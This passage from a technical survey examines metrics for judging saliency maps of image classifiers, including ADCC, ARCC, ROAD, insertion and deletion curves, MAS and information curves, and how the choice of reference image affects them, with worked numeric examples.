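Poppi and colleagues combine Average Drop with two other quantities. Complexity is the average value of the scaled map, so a map that marks everything scores 1. Coherency measures whether the method gives the same map again when it explains the mixture instead of the original. It is the correlation between the two maps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The composite, which they call Average DCC or ADCC, is the harmonic mean of the three, with all quantities as fractions:

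ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop)]

A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest term, so one very bad value makes the whole score low. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency because its map is the same for every image, but its complexity is almost 1, which brings its ADCC down to 0.01%.

The composite score, ADCC, can rank a different method first than Average Drop does. On two ResNeXt networks, Grad-CAM had the highest ADCC, although its Average Drop was the worst among the real methods. Its maps were smaller, and the ADCC formula gives map size the same weight as confidence. Poppi and colleagues do not derive that weighting from anything about faithfulness.

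This defence does not stop the flat map of 0.5. The flat map has a complexity of 0.5 and a coherency of 1, and with the invented drop of 10% its ADCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73. Suppose the map of the dog has a complexity of 0.2 and a coherency of 0.85. With its 30% drop, its ADCC is 0.78, only slightly higher, and it would score below the flat map if its drop were more than about 41%. Grad-CAM had a drop of 66% on VGG-16 and an ADCC of 0.54.

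Papers also define ADCC differently. *JAFAR* (2025), a paper on sharpening the coarse features inside networks, uses a hard mask that keeps every pixel with a positive value, and measures complexity by counting the non-zero pixels. This complexity measure would penalize the flat map, because nearly all its pixels are non-zero, but the paper's ADCC figures aren't comparable with those of Poppi and colleagues. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) relies mainly on ADCC, Increase in Confidence and Average Drop in Deletion, but warns that such measures may not fully capture how well a map explains.

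### Testing the tests against known answers

Domeniconi and colleagues examined which measures can be trusted and proposed a replacement for ADCC. They began with three trivial maps. The first gives each pixel a random value between 0 and 1. The second, like Fake-CAM, is 1 everywhere except for one pixel at 0. The third, HalfCAM, is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Because of those two pixels, scaling the map to the range from 0 to 1 leaves it unchanged. A completely flat map can't be scaled this way, because scaling divides by the map's range, which would be zero.

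They scored these maps and real ones, including Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, on 1,000 random ImageNet images with four networks: ResNet18, VGG11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny. Average Drop and ADCC both wrongly gave HalfCAM values comparable to those of real methods.

Their replacement, ARCC, keeps coherency and complexity but puts ROAD in place of Average Drop:

ARCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD]

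ROAD compares the score after removing a map's highest-ranked pixels with the score after removing its lowest-ranked ones, and fills the gaps from the surrounding pixels. A larger difference is better. HalfCAM ranks almost all pixels equally, so the two removals should have about the same effect. ROAD and ARCC gave low scores to all three trivial maps.

Domeniconi and colleagues made a dataset of images for which the correct map is known. Each image shows a circle, square or triangle, filled or empty, which gives six classes. They varied the shape's colour, size, rotation and position, and placed it on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All classes shared the same backgrounds, so the background could not reveal the class, and the correct map marks only the pixels of the shape. The test images used backgrounds that were absent from training, and the networks reached about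 99% accuracy.

They then ran ten attribution methods on the four networks, five from the class activation family and five others, including integrated gradients. They measured how closely each map matched the correct one using cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two maps regardless of their overall magnitude, and calculated how well each measure's scores correlated with that similarity. ARCC had the highest correlation and Average Drop the lowest. They repeated this on FunnyBirds, using that benchmark's own score instead of the similarity. There ARCC and ROAD were about level, and Average Drop was again last. The correlation is described as Pearson's in the main text but as Spearman's, which uses only ranks, in the caption of the results, so it is unclear which was used.

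The evidence against Average Drop is strong, because it came last on two datasets with different kinds of correct answer. The evidence that ARCC is better than ROAD is weaker, because ARCC lost its lead on FunnyBirds and its preference for small maps gives it an advantage on this dataset, where many of the shapes are deliberately very small. The correct maps also assume that a network uses the whole shape. A network might instead tell a filled triangle from a filled square by its corners, and then a map that marked only the corners would be right but score badly.

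Unlike ROAD, ARCC can change when a map's values change but the order of its pixels doesn't. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which keeps the order of the pixels but turns 0.01 into 0.56. The map then spread over much more of the picture. ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

They also used ARCC to judge their own method, RefineCAM, which multiplies the maps from several layers of a network. Multiplying values between 0 and 1 tends to shrink a map, which ARCC rewards directly, so RefineCAM's scores deserve some caution. Even so, the results were mixed. With ResNet18, the refinement raised the score of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51, but with Swin-Tiny it lowered the scores of four of the five methods.

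### Sufficiency without an order

A good result on a single mixture means that what the mask kept is enough, at the strength the mask kept it, but not that the map ranks the pixels correctly. In the four-pixel example, the correct map, (4, 3, 1, 0), preserved 6.5 of the 8 points. The map (3, 4, 4, 0) wrongly puts the third pixel, worth 1 point, above the first, worth 4. But its mask, (0.75, 1, 1, 0), preserves 7 points because it keeps more in total.

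Insertion and deletion have the opposite limitation, because they use only the ranking of the map's scores, not their values, as Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*.

Some researchers make the single-mixture test depend on the map's ranking of pixels by fixing how much of the image stays visible. *Score-CAM* (2019) blacks out half the pixels before measuring Average Drop. *TAME* (2023) keeps only a chosen percentage of pixels, those with the highest map values, to check whether the map orders pixels by importance, and notes that a smaller percentage makes the test much harder. With the visible fraction fixed, a broad map has no advantage, and HalfCAM's pixels would be chosen almost at random. The result still depends on the percentage, because two maps can have the same top half of pixels but completely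 different top tenths.

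## Following the whole path: insertion, deletion and information curves

A path test records the classifier's score at many stages between the image and the reference, so it doesn't depend on one chosen percentage. Researchers usually plot the deletion and insertion scores as curves and summarize each curve by the area under it (AUC).

### The procedure

The deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their value in the map, highest first.
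2. Choose how many pixels to replace at a time.
3. Score the original image.
4. Replace the next group of pixels with the reference's pixels and score the mixture. Repeat until only the reference is left.
5. Plot the scores against the share of pixels replaced, from 0 to 1, and compute the area under the curve.

Insertion follows the same steps in the other direction, from the reference to the image. A good map makes the score fall early in deletion and rise early in insertion, so a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve indicate a good map.

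Suppose an image consists of four patches, the reference is black for both tests, and the classifier gives these (invented) probabilities for the image's class:

| Patches changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The area under the curve between two neighbouring points is the average of their scores times the step width, here 0.25. The strips under the deletion curve have areas of 0.1625, 0.0688, 0.025 and 0.0088, which add up to 0.265. The same calculation gives 0.54 for insertion. More than half of the deletion area lies in the first strip, so that area depends mostly on what the map ranks highest.

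Implementations differ in ways that change the results. InterpretDL, a library of explanation methods, ranks pixels by absolute value when a map has separate values for each colour channel, so a pixel that strongly lowers the score ranks as high as one that strongly raises it. Its code uses a mid-grey reference, although its documentation describes the reference as all zeros. It also reports the plain average of the scores instead of the area under the curve, which would give 0.304 for the deletion curve above.

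The same code omits the reference from the insertion curve and, at the end, scores both a nearly complete image and the complete one. With its default of 20 steps, this adds about 0.04 to the insertion score of every map for an image like the one above. The ranking of the maps stays the same, but the scores are not comparable with those from other programs. Ties are a more serious problem because the code changes only pixels whose map value is strictly above a threshold. If 40% of a map is zero, as can happen with Grad-CAM, deletion never replaces those pixels.

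The step size also affects the measured area. Changing a 224 × 224 image one pixel at a time would take 50,176 runs of the network, so *Poly-CAM* uses 224 steps of 224 pixels. Suppose a probability falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.10 while the first 1% of the pixels are removed, then stays there. The true area is 0.104, but 20 equal steps give 0.12, because the first step spreads the fall over 5% of the pixels. Competing methods often differ by about as much as this error of 0.016.

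### Region perturbation and RISE

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended a test that flipped pixels one by one from black-and-white images to colour photographs. Their version, region perturbation, divides each photograph into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and replaces the squares with random values, most relevant first. They considered a region highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, so they didn't want the result to depend on one particular kind of replacement. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance, and stopped each time after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they weren't interested in how a map orders the irrelevant parts.

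Their summary is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. With xₖ for the image after k replacements and L for the number of replacements, it is

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σₖ [f(x) − f(xₖ)], for k = 0 to L

averaged over all images. This is the original score minus the average score along the path, so a large AOPC is good. For the four patches it is 0.90 − 0.304 = 0.596.

Samek and colleagues compared three methods on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network while keeping its total constant, did best on all three datasets. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, gradient maps did worse than a random order. The classifier was trained on a different collection of scenes, and Samek and colleagues think the gradients were unreliable on photographs unlike those in training. All the methods had a smaller lead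 over the random order on scenes than on ImageNet's objects, because a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere. A small lead can therefore come from the images as well as from the map.

Petsiuk and colleagues followed the whole path, added the insertion test, and used a different reference for each test. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because restoring pixels to a plain canvas can create evidence that was never in the photograph. If the restored region is oval, for example, the classifier may label it a balloon. This happens less with a blurred canvas, which leaves no sharp border around the restored region. They add that blurring raises every method's insertion score, but this is a weaker reason because raising a score doesn't make it more accurate.

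Deletion sets the pixels to a constant because blurring a small region removes too little. A good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings and from the coarse pattern that blurring leaves, so the score would stay high even if the map had found the right region. Using a constant for deletion and a blur for insertion makes sense, but the two curves for one map then don't share an end-point. Deletion ends at the score of a black image, and insertion starts at the score of a blurred one.

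### Curves from different models

In the first results with the insertion and deletion tests, on ImageNet, RISE had an insertion score of 0.727 with ResNet50 and 0.666 with VGG16. Its deletion scores, where lower is better, were 0.108 with ResNet50 and 0.098 with VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues say that the values are better for ResNet50, as one would expect of a better classifier, but this is true only of insertion. VGG16 had better deletion scores with all four methods they tested. A likely explanation is that ResNet50 gives higher probabilities along the whole path, which raises the areas under both curves.

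We can reproduce the pattern with the four patches. Suppose a second model gives exactly half the probability of the first at every stage. Its deletion area is 0.133 instead of 0.265, which looks better, and its insertion area is 0.27 instead of 0.54, which looks worse. Yet both models lose the same fraction of their score at each step. Rescaling by the end-points removes the difference:

rescaled AUC = (AUC − f(r)) / (f(x) − f(r))

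For both models this gives 0.278 for deletion and 0.591 for insertion. If the two tests use different references, each needs its own f(r).

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, use a similar correction to compare a network they designed to be interpretable with others. They point out that insertion and deletion curves aren't directly comparable between models that differ in calibration, the relation between the probabilities a model gives and how often it is right. They average the curves over all images, then rescale by the highest and lowest points of the average curve, not by its end-points.

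The two corrections agree if the curve only rises or only falls. Suppose the insertion scores for the four patches were 0.02, 0.30, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.90, with the drop at the end because the last patch shows something that distracts the classifier. Rescaling by the end-points gives 0.634, while rescaling by the highest and lowest points gives 0.599. With either correction, it helps to average the curves before rescaling, because a blurred image may still get a probability of 0.80 when the original gets 0.90. Rescaling that image's curve alone would multiply every difference in area by ten.

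Rescaling doesn't remove every difference in calibration. Dividing all of a model's logits by 2 makes its probabilities less extreme but never changes which class ranks first. Suppose the model has two classes and the other class always has a logit of 0. The deletion probabilities 0.90, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02 then become 0.75, 0.45, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.125. The rescaled area rises from 0.278 to 0.348, although the map and the model's decisions are the same.

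Logits avoid this problem. The logits behind the original deletion curve are 2.20, −0.41, −1.73, −2.94 and −3.89. Dividing them all by 2 also halves the distance between the end-points, so the rescaled area stays at 0.396. Logits need rescaling anyway, because the raw area, −1.48 here, is hard to interpret on its own.

The choice between probabilities and logits also changes how much each part of the path matters. The step from 0.05 to 0.02 makes up 3% of the total fall in probability but 16% of the fall in the logit. A probability curve therefore depends mainly on the stage where the classifier's prediction changes, while a logit curve is more affected by the pixels removed after that.

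### Fine-grained and spread-out maps

Deletion and insertion favour different kinds of map. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) showed this in *Making Sense of Dependence* with their own method, which hides random patches of the image and measures how strongly the output depends on each patch. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the network MobileNetV2, replacing a 6 × 6 grid of patches with a finer 10 × 10 grid improved the deletion area from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion area from 0.402 to 0.340.

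They explain that a sharp map does well on deletion because it ranks the decisive region first, so the score drops quickly. Insertion starts from an image without content, where a map that covers a wider area also brings in secondary evidence. Their comparison of methods shows the same tendency. In the table, integrated gradients gives a fine-grained map, while RISE gives a smooth one because it uses masks on a 7 × 7 grid.

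| Method | EfficientNet, deletion (lower is better) | EfficientNet, insertion (higher is better) | ResNet50, deletion | ResNet50, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.078 | 0.248 | 0.138 | 0.386 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.112 | 0.316 | 0.124 | 0.497 |
| RISE | 0.113 | 0.439 | 0.114 | 0.554 |
| Novello and colleagues' method | 0.094 | 0.366 | 0.105 | 0.481 |

On EfficientNet, integrated gradients is the best of the four on deletion and the worst on insertion, and RISE is the reverse. On ResNet50, RISE beats integrated gradients on both tests, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) found the same split on ImageNet. LRP and DeepLIFT, another method that works backwards from the output, had the best deletion score, 0.014, but insertion scores of only 0.28. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50,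 but its deletion score was three times as high as theirs.

Fine-grained maps also do well on deletion because removing scattered pixels damages the image. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) showed in experiments that scattered noise disturbs a network's output more than changes within one detailed region. If a map marks thousands of isolated pixels, blacking them out covers the photograph with dark specks, which may themselves make the classifier fail. The deletion area can therefore be small even if the map has not found the evidence the classifier used. For this reason, the paper proposes a test that inserts regions instead of removing them.

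Novello and colleagues prefer deletion because its early mixtures stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary reference image. Their argument is convincing when the map marks a few compact patches, but weaker when it marks scattered pixels, because then even the first mixtures look unlike any photograph. They also used a black reference for both tests, so their objection to insertion applies less to RISE, which starts insertion from a blurred image.

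### Subtracting one curve from the other

*Poly-CAM* combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.54 − 0.265 = 0.275 for the four patches. The paper uses a blurred reference for both tests.

Using one reference for both tests gives the difference between their areas a natural zero, which neither area has alone. Keeping the top quarter of the pixels is then the same as removing the bottom three quarters, so the insertion curve of a map is the deletion curve of the reversed map, read backwards. A random order is still random when reversed, so its two areas should be equal on average. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for random maps that fit this. They were 0.227 on both tests with VGG-16, and 0.355 and 0.356 with ResNet-34. Symmetric Relevance Gain, covered in the next section, relies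 on the same relation between the two curves.

Yang and colleagues propose a measure of this type, which they call DiffID, for the difference between the insertion and deletion games:

ψ(δ) = f(Ins(x, 1 − δ)) − f(Del(x, δ))

Here Ins(x, 1 − δ) is the reference with the top share 1 − δ of the pixels restored, and Del(x, δ) is the image with the top share δ replaced. Both mixtures keep the same number of original pixels, the most important ones in Ins and the least important in Del. The paper describes Del as removing the least salient pixels, but that would make the two mixtures identical and ψ always zero, so the intended pixels must be the most salient.

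For the four patches, ψ is 0, 0.40, 0.45, 0.25 and 0 as δ goes from 0 to 1. The area under this curve is 0.275, which equals the insertion area minus the deletion area. Plotting ψ also shows where along the path the top and bottom pixels differ most, which here is the halfway point.

Yang and colleagues want to reduce the effect of distribution shift, the difference between the mixtures and the images the model learned from. Both mixtures at a given δ have the same number of replaced pixels, so the researchers expect subtraction to cancel only part of the effect. They also fill the gaps with the image's mean value instead of black, to avoid sharp edges. However, two mixtures with the same number of replaced pixels can still differ from the training images by different amounts. For example, one may show a complete dog on a plain background, and the other a lawn with a plain dog-shaped patch.

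They introduced DiffID together with their own attribution method, a version of integrated gradients that uses training images with similar outputs as references, and they say that this method consistently outperforms the others. Their separate insertion and deletion scores don't fully support this. With ResNet-34, the plain gradient scored 0.487 for insertion and 0.175 for deletion, a difference of 0.312, while their method scored 0.547 and 0.257, a difference of 0.290. With VGG-16, their method is well ahead, with a difference of 0.312 against 0.214. The table may contain a misprint, since the gradient's deletion score on ResNet-34 is far below all the others.

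The subtraction also hides information. An insertion score of 0.50 with a deletion score of 0.05 gives the same difference as 0.65 with 0.20, although the first pair is typical of a fine-grained map and the second of a spread-out one. A paper that reports the difference should also report both scores.

### Using the size of the attributions

All these curves depend only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels. Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (2024), object that adding the same constant to every value in a map leaves the scores unchanged, even though the map then gives credit to pixels that had none. They want the size of each attribution to be proportional to the change its pixel causes in the output.

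Their measure, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), adds a second curve to the insertion or deletion curve. After the first k groups of pixels, the second curve shows how much of the map's total has been used up:

density(k) = (sum of |a| over the first k groups) / (sum of |a| over all groups)

penalty(k) = |score(k) − density(k)|

MAS first rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and adjusts them so that they never reverse direction. For insertion, MAS is the area under the scores minus the area under the penalty. For deletion, where lower is better, the density runs from 1 down to 0 and the penalty is added.

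Take two maps that rank the four patches in the same order, with attributions of (40, 30, 20, 10) and (60, 25, 10, 5):

| Patches restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled insertion score | 0 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Density, map (40, 30, 20, 10) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Density, map (60, 25, 10, 5) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 |

Both maps score 0.591 on ordinary insertion. The penalty is 0.034 for the first map and 0.134 for the second, so their MAS insertion scores are 0.557 and 0.457. The second map gives the first patch 60% of the credit, but restoring that patch recovers only 32% of the score.

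The second map does better on deletion, because removing the first patch lowers the score by 57%, close to the map's 60% share for that patch. To avoid any penalty, a map would need shares of 0.32, 0.34, 0.23 and 0.11 for insertion but 0.57, 0.28, 0.11 and 0.03 for deletion, so no map can avoid it on both. The same conflict between keeping and removing appeared with the product x₁·x₂. Walker and colleagues recommend the difference between the two MAS scores, which is a compromise that doesn't resolve the conflict.

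MAS also uses absolute values, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class adds to the density as if it counted in favour. But the adjusted insertion scores can't fall, so MAS penalizes a map that correctly marks evidence against the class.

Walker and colleagues illustrate their measure with a photograph of a warplane and two maps, one noisy and one clean. The noisy map has an insertion score of 0.992, and the clean one, from a method called guided backpropagation, has 0.975. The penalty is 0.183 for the noisy map and 0.067 for the clean one, so the clean map scores higher under MAS, 0.908 to 0.809. They describe this as the expected result, but the expectation comes from looking at the maps, and a test is supposed to determine whether the network used the faint pixels in the noisy map.

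They also measured how consistently each test ranks three very different maps from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the order is always the same. On ImageNet with the network ResNet-101, insertion alone scored 0.479, deletion alone 0.378, insertion minus deletion 0.657, and the MAS difference 0.715. With a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, using the attribution sizes helped more, raising alpha from 0.448 to 0.650. On satellite photographs with ResNet-101, all the differences scored low, and even the MAS difference reached only 0.237.

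These figures are a good reason to subtract the two areas, which takes almost no extra computation once both curves exist. They are weaker evidence that MAS is right, because a test that always gave the best score to the map with the fewest bright pixels would also be perfectly consistent, whatever parts of the image the network had used.

### Curves against the amount of information

In the tests so far, the horizontal axis is the share of pixels changed. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) argue in *XRAI* that this is unfair to maps that mark connected regions. A grainy map can spread the same number of pixels over much more of the picture. Pixels on edges can also convey more than pixels in a smooth area, just as a sketch of a cat is easier to recognize than a small patch of its fur.

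They therefore measure how much information each mixture contains. They start from a fully blurred image and sharpen the regions that the map ranks highest, so the result looks like a photograph with only part of the scene in focus. They compress this mixture losslessly in the WebP image format and divide its file size by that of the original image. Blurred images produce smaller files than detailed ones because they are more regular. This ratio, called the information level, replaces the share of pixels on the horizontal axis.

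The Accuracy Information Curve (AIC) plots the share of images the classifier labels correctly at each information level. The Softmax Information Curve (SIC), also plotted against information level, shows the probability of the original label on the mixture divided by its probability on the original image. This division removes part of the difference in confidence between models but does not account for the blurred image's score. A larger area under either curve indicates a better explanation.

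Suppose two maps each sharpen 10% of the pixels and the classifier gives both mixtures the same probability. One map sharpens a single region, and the file reaches 20% of its full size. The other sharpens scattered pixels, which compress badly, and the file reaches 45%. A curve against the share of pixels would show the two maps as equal, but with file size on the axis the compact map reaches the same height much earlier and gets the larger area. (The file sizes are invented.)

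File size is a proxy for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the image's content is, which Kapishnikov and colleagues say isn't feasible to measure exactly. MATLAB's entropy function, which Samek and colleagues used to measure how complex their maps were, calculates an entropy from how often each pixel value occurs. But this entropy stays the same when pixels change places, so it wouldn't penalize a grainy map for being scattered. That same flaw was one reason for abandoning the share of pixels. In *Geometrically Guided Integrated Gradients*, Rahman, Lewis and Plis (2022) also start from a fully blurred image, add back the top-ranked pixels, and measure accuracy and relative softmax.

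Kapishnikov and colleagues used the curves to compare maps on ImageNet, including those of XRAI, their own method, which adds up integrated gradients over segments of the image and ranks the segments. These are the areas for two networks:

| Method | ResNet50, SIC | ResNet50, AIC | Inception, SIC | Inception, AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
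| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Gradient times input | 0.315 | 0.392 | 0.298 | 0.409 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

XRAI and Grad-CAM score almost the same, with Grad-CAM slightly ahead on SIC with ResNet50. The edge detector has no access to the classifier, yet it beats integrated gradients with a black reference on AIC with ResNet50. A moderate area under the curve can therefore come from the structure of the photograph alone, so a method's score means little unless it is compared with those of an edge detector and a random order.

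Kapishnikov and colleagues validate the curves by noting that they agree with visual inspection and with tests that compare the maps to outlines of the objects. This agreement is evidence that the maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model. The paper introduces both XRAI, which builds connected regions, and a measure designed not to disadvantage such regions, so XRAI's high scores deserve some caution. The choice of axis probably doesn't explain why Grad-CAM beats integrated gradients, because Haddad and colleagues found the same ranking with ordinary insertion on another network.

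The published code differs from this description. According to Walker and colleagues, it blurs the image in separate polygonal tiles, each with its own noise, and sharpens the pixels in groups of increasing size. It also adjusts the curves so that they never fall. Kapishnikov and colleagues describe an image of a cat and a dog in which adding the region with the cat raises the probability of "cat" from near 0 to 1.0, and adding the dog lowers it to 0.6. After the adjustment, the curve would stay at 1.0, so a map that ranked the dog just below the cat would not be penalized.

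## Choosing the reference image

Every test described so far needs an image that represents missing information. Picard and colleagues want this image to remove the information in the pixels it replaces while keeping the mixtures similar to the model's training photographs. None of the common reference images does both well, and changing the reference can change which of two maps scores better.

### Flat colours and the black beetle

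The usual reference image is black. It is the same for every image, needs no computation, and contains no shapes that a classifier might recognize. But a pixel in a real image can be black too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates the problem using a model that predicts a patient's risk from measurements such as blood sugar. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so zero doesn't mean that the measurement is missing. If a patient had that level, integrated gradients with a reference of zero would give blood sugar no credit for the prediction.

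The formula for integrated gradients contains the factor (xᵢ − rᵢ), so a pixel that equals the reference gets zero attribution, however strongly the classifier depends on it. Kapishnikov and colleagues show a photograph of a black beetle for which a black reference leaves the centre of the beetle unmarked and marks bright background pixels instead. Any other flat colour has the same effect on the pixels that match it.

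A model with two input pixels shows how much the maps can differ. Pixel 1 is part of the beetle and is black (0), pixel 2 is part of the background and is white (1), and the score is f(x) = 3 − 3x₁ + x₂. The score therefore depends mainly on the beetle being dark.

| Reference | f(x) − f(r) | Attribution of the beetle pixel | Attribution of the background pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 | 1 |
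| White | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

All three maps are complete. A deletion test with a black reference misses the beetle pixel, as the map does, because replacing that pixel with black changes nothing. A map that ranks the beetle first therefore doesn't score higher for it.

Kapishnikov and colleagues use two references, black and white. A pixel's distances from black and from white add up to 1, so they argue that every pixel gets an equal chance of credit. In the example, the average of the black and white maps is (1.5, 0.5), which gives credit to both pixels, but a grey reference gives the same map. A mid-grey pixel is equally far from black and white in opposite directions, so in a linear model its two attributions cancel, and the blind spot moves to grey. In a real network the gradients differ between the two fades, so the cancellation is usually partial.

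*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also considers a maximum-distance reference, which replaces each value with whichever end of the valid range is further away, so no pixel can match its reference value. In the beetle example, the map is (3, 1). But the reference is a crude negative of the photograph, so it still contains much of the information it is supposed to remove.

Other flat references use the dataset's average or median colour, the image's average colour, or a random colour. An average colour usually contrasts less with the rest of the picture than black does, but whether a network treats it as empty depends on the network's training. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) found this by covering random patches of each photograph with the dataset's average colour and testing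 two versions of ResNet50. The standard version soon lost confidence in the correct class. The other version, whose training included many altered copies of photographs, remained confident even when the patches covered most of the picture.

### Blur, noise and shuffled pixels

A blurred copy avoids sharp borders and also matches what people mean by an unclear picture. But blurring hardly changes a pixel that looks like its neighbours, so integrated gradients with a blurred reference favours edges and texture. The middle of a uniformly black beetle looks almost the same when blurred, so a blurred reference doesn't solve the beetle problem either.

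Random noise isn't biased towards any colour, but a single noise image will match some of the photograph's pixels by chance and leave random gaps in the map. The usual solution is to average over many noise images. The expected gradients method does this efficiently by drawing a new reference and a new stage of the fade for each gradient it computes. Kapishnikov and colleagues object that random references make the map change from run to run. Averaging reduces this variation but requires choosing a distribution of noise instead of a single image. In a linear model, averaging over noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 again gives the map for a grey reference.

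The reference can also be noise centred on the photograph. If the noise has a small spread, the picture remains recognizable, so the reference removes little of it. As the spread grows, the result approaches uniform noise.

Picard and colleagues also try shuffling the photograph's pixels. Shuffling across the whole image keeps every colour but destroys the layout, while shuffling within a small area preserves the coarse layout. An image can also be written as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength (its magnitude) and a position (its phase). They create two further references by scrambling either the magnitudes or the phases, which destroys one kind of information and keeps the other.

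Blücher and colleagues also include the option of filling the gaps with pixels from a random training image. Each filled patch is then realistic on its own, but the input combines two conflicting photographs, and the network's confidence drops steeply. Developers can also deliberately choose a second image of a different class, a technique that the next section covers.

### Generated infill

Instead of using a fixed reference, one can fill each gap with something that fits its surroundings. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, uses a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visual artefacts, but the deletion curve for integrated gradients still fell fastest at first and then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, which are images changed in ways that mislead a network without altering what they show. ROAD also fills gaps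 using the surrounding pixels, and is one of the methods for dealing with distribution shift.

A diffusion model, a type of image generator, can fill large gaps with plausible scenery. To compare it with simpler fills, Blücher and colleagues replaced patches of a photograph in random order and measured the area under the curve of the original class's probability as more patches were replaced. They call this area the R-OMS score and take a high score as a sign that the network can still use what remains of the photograph. The diffusion model scored highest on both versions of ResNet50.

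They also tested a vision transformer, which can process an image with some patches left out. Its scores with diffusion infill were close to its scores without those patches. This is good evidence for generated infill, because leaving a patch out requires no reference image.

Picard and colleagues object that an image generator can restore the evidence it is supposed to remove. Suppose a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes it first. Because the rest of the image still shows a dog in a snowy landscape, the generator fills the gap with snow. The classifier's score barely changes, and the correct map does badly on the test. If the test removes the dog instead, the generator may add even more snow.

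They also show a photograph for which one map selected scattered pixels and another selected pixels in a more structured way. The diffusion model rebuilt an image with the same content in both cases, so the deletion test could not distinguish between the maps.

The R-OMS score doesn't resolve this dispute, because a network's confidence stays high whether the mixture looks natural or the infill has put the evidence back. The vision transformer result is more convincing, but it comes from patches chosen at random. A deletion test removes the most important patches, where restored evidence matters most.

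### A reversal on two pixels

Changing the reference can reverse a ranking even for a simple model. For example, the linear classifier f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ gives the image x = (0.9, 0.6) a score of 2.1. We run the deletion test on this image with a black reference and then with a grey one, deleting the two pixels in both possible orders.

| Reference | Pixel replaced first | Scores along the path | AUC (lower is better) |
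|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | Pixel 1 | 2.1, 1.2, 0 | 1.125 |
| Black (0) | Pixel 2 | 2.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.975 |
| Grey (0.5) | Pixel 1 | 2.1, 1.7, 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Grey (0.5) | Pixel 2 | 2.1, 1.9, 1.5 | 1.85 |

In a linear model, replacing pixel i with its reference value rᵢ lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the pixel's weight and xᵢ is its original value. For any such model, the best order for both deletion and insertion runs from the largest drop to the smallest. With a black reference, the drops are 0.9 for pixel 1 and 1.2 for pixel 2, so the better map ranks pixel 2 first. With a grey reference, the drops are 0.4 and 0.2, so the better map ranks pixel 1 first.

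Picard and colleagues state two propositions about linear models. The first is that, if the reference is zero, the methods with the best deletion score are gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE. This is correct because, in a linear model, the first three give pixel i a score of wᵢxᵢ. RISE gives half of that plus a constant, so the ranking of the pixels is the same.

According to the second proposition, when the perturbation adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Both rank the pixels by weight, largest first.

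The proof has a sign error. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a pixel raises the score by wᵢ/2 on average. Lower scores are better in a deletion test, so the best order starts with the smallest weight, not the largest. In the example, adding noise to pixel 1 first gives an expected AUC of 2.725, and adding it to pixel 2 first gives 2.975. The plain gradient ranks pixel 2 first, so it gives the worse order. The proposition would hold if the noise were subtracted.

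In their list of reference images, the noise replaces the pixels instead of being added to them. The expected drop is then wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5), the same as for a grey reference, and neither the plain gradient nor gradient times input gives the best order in the example. The general point, that the best map for a linear model depends on the reference, is still correct.

### Eleven references on real networks

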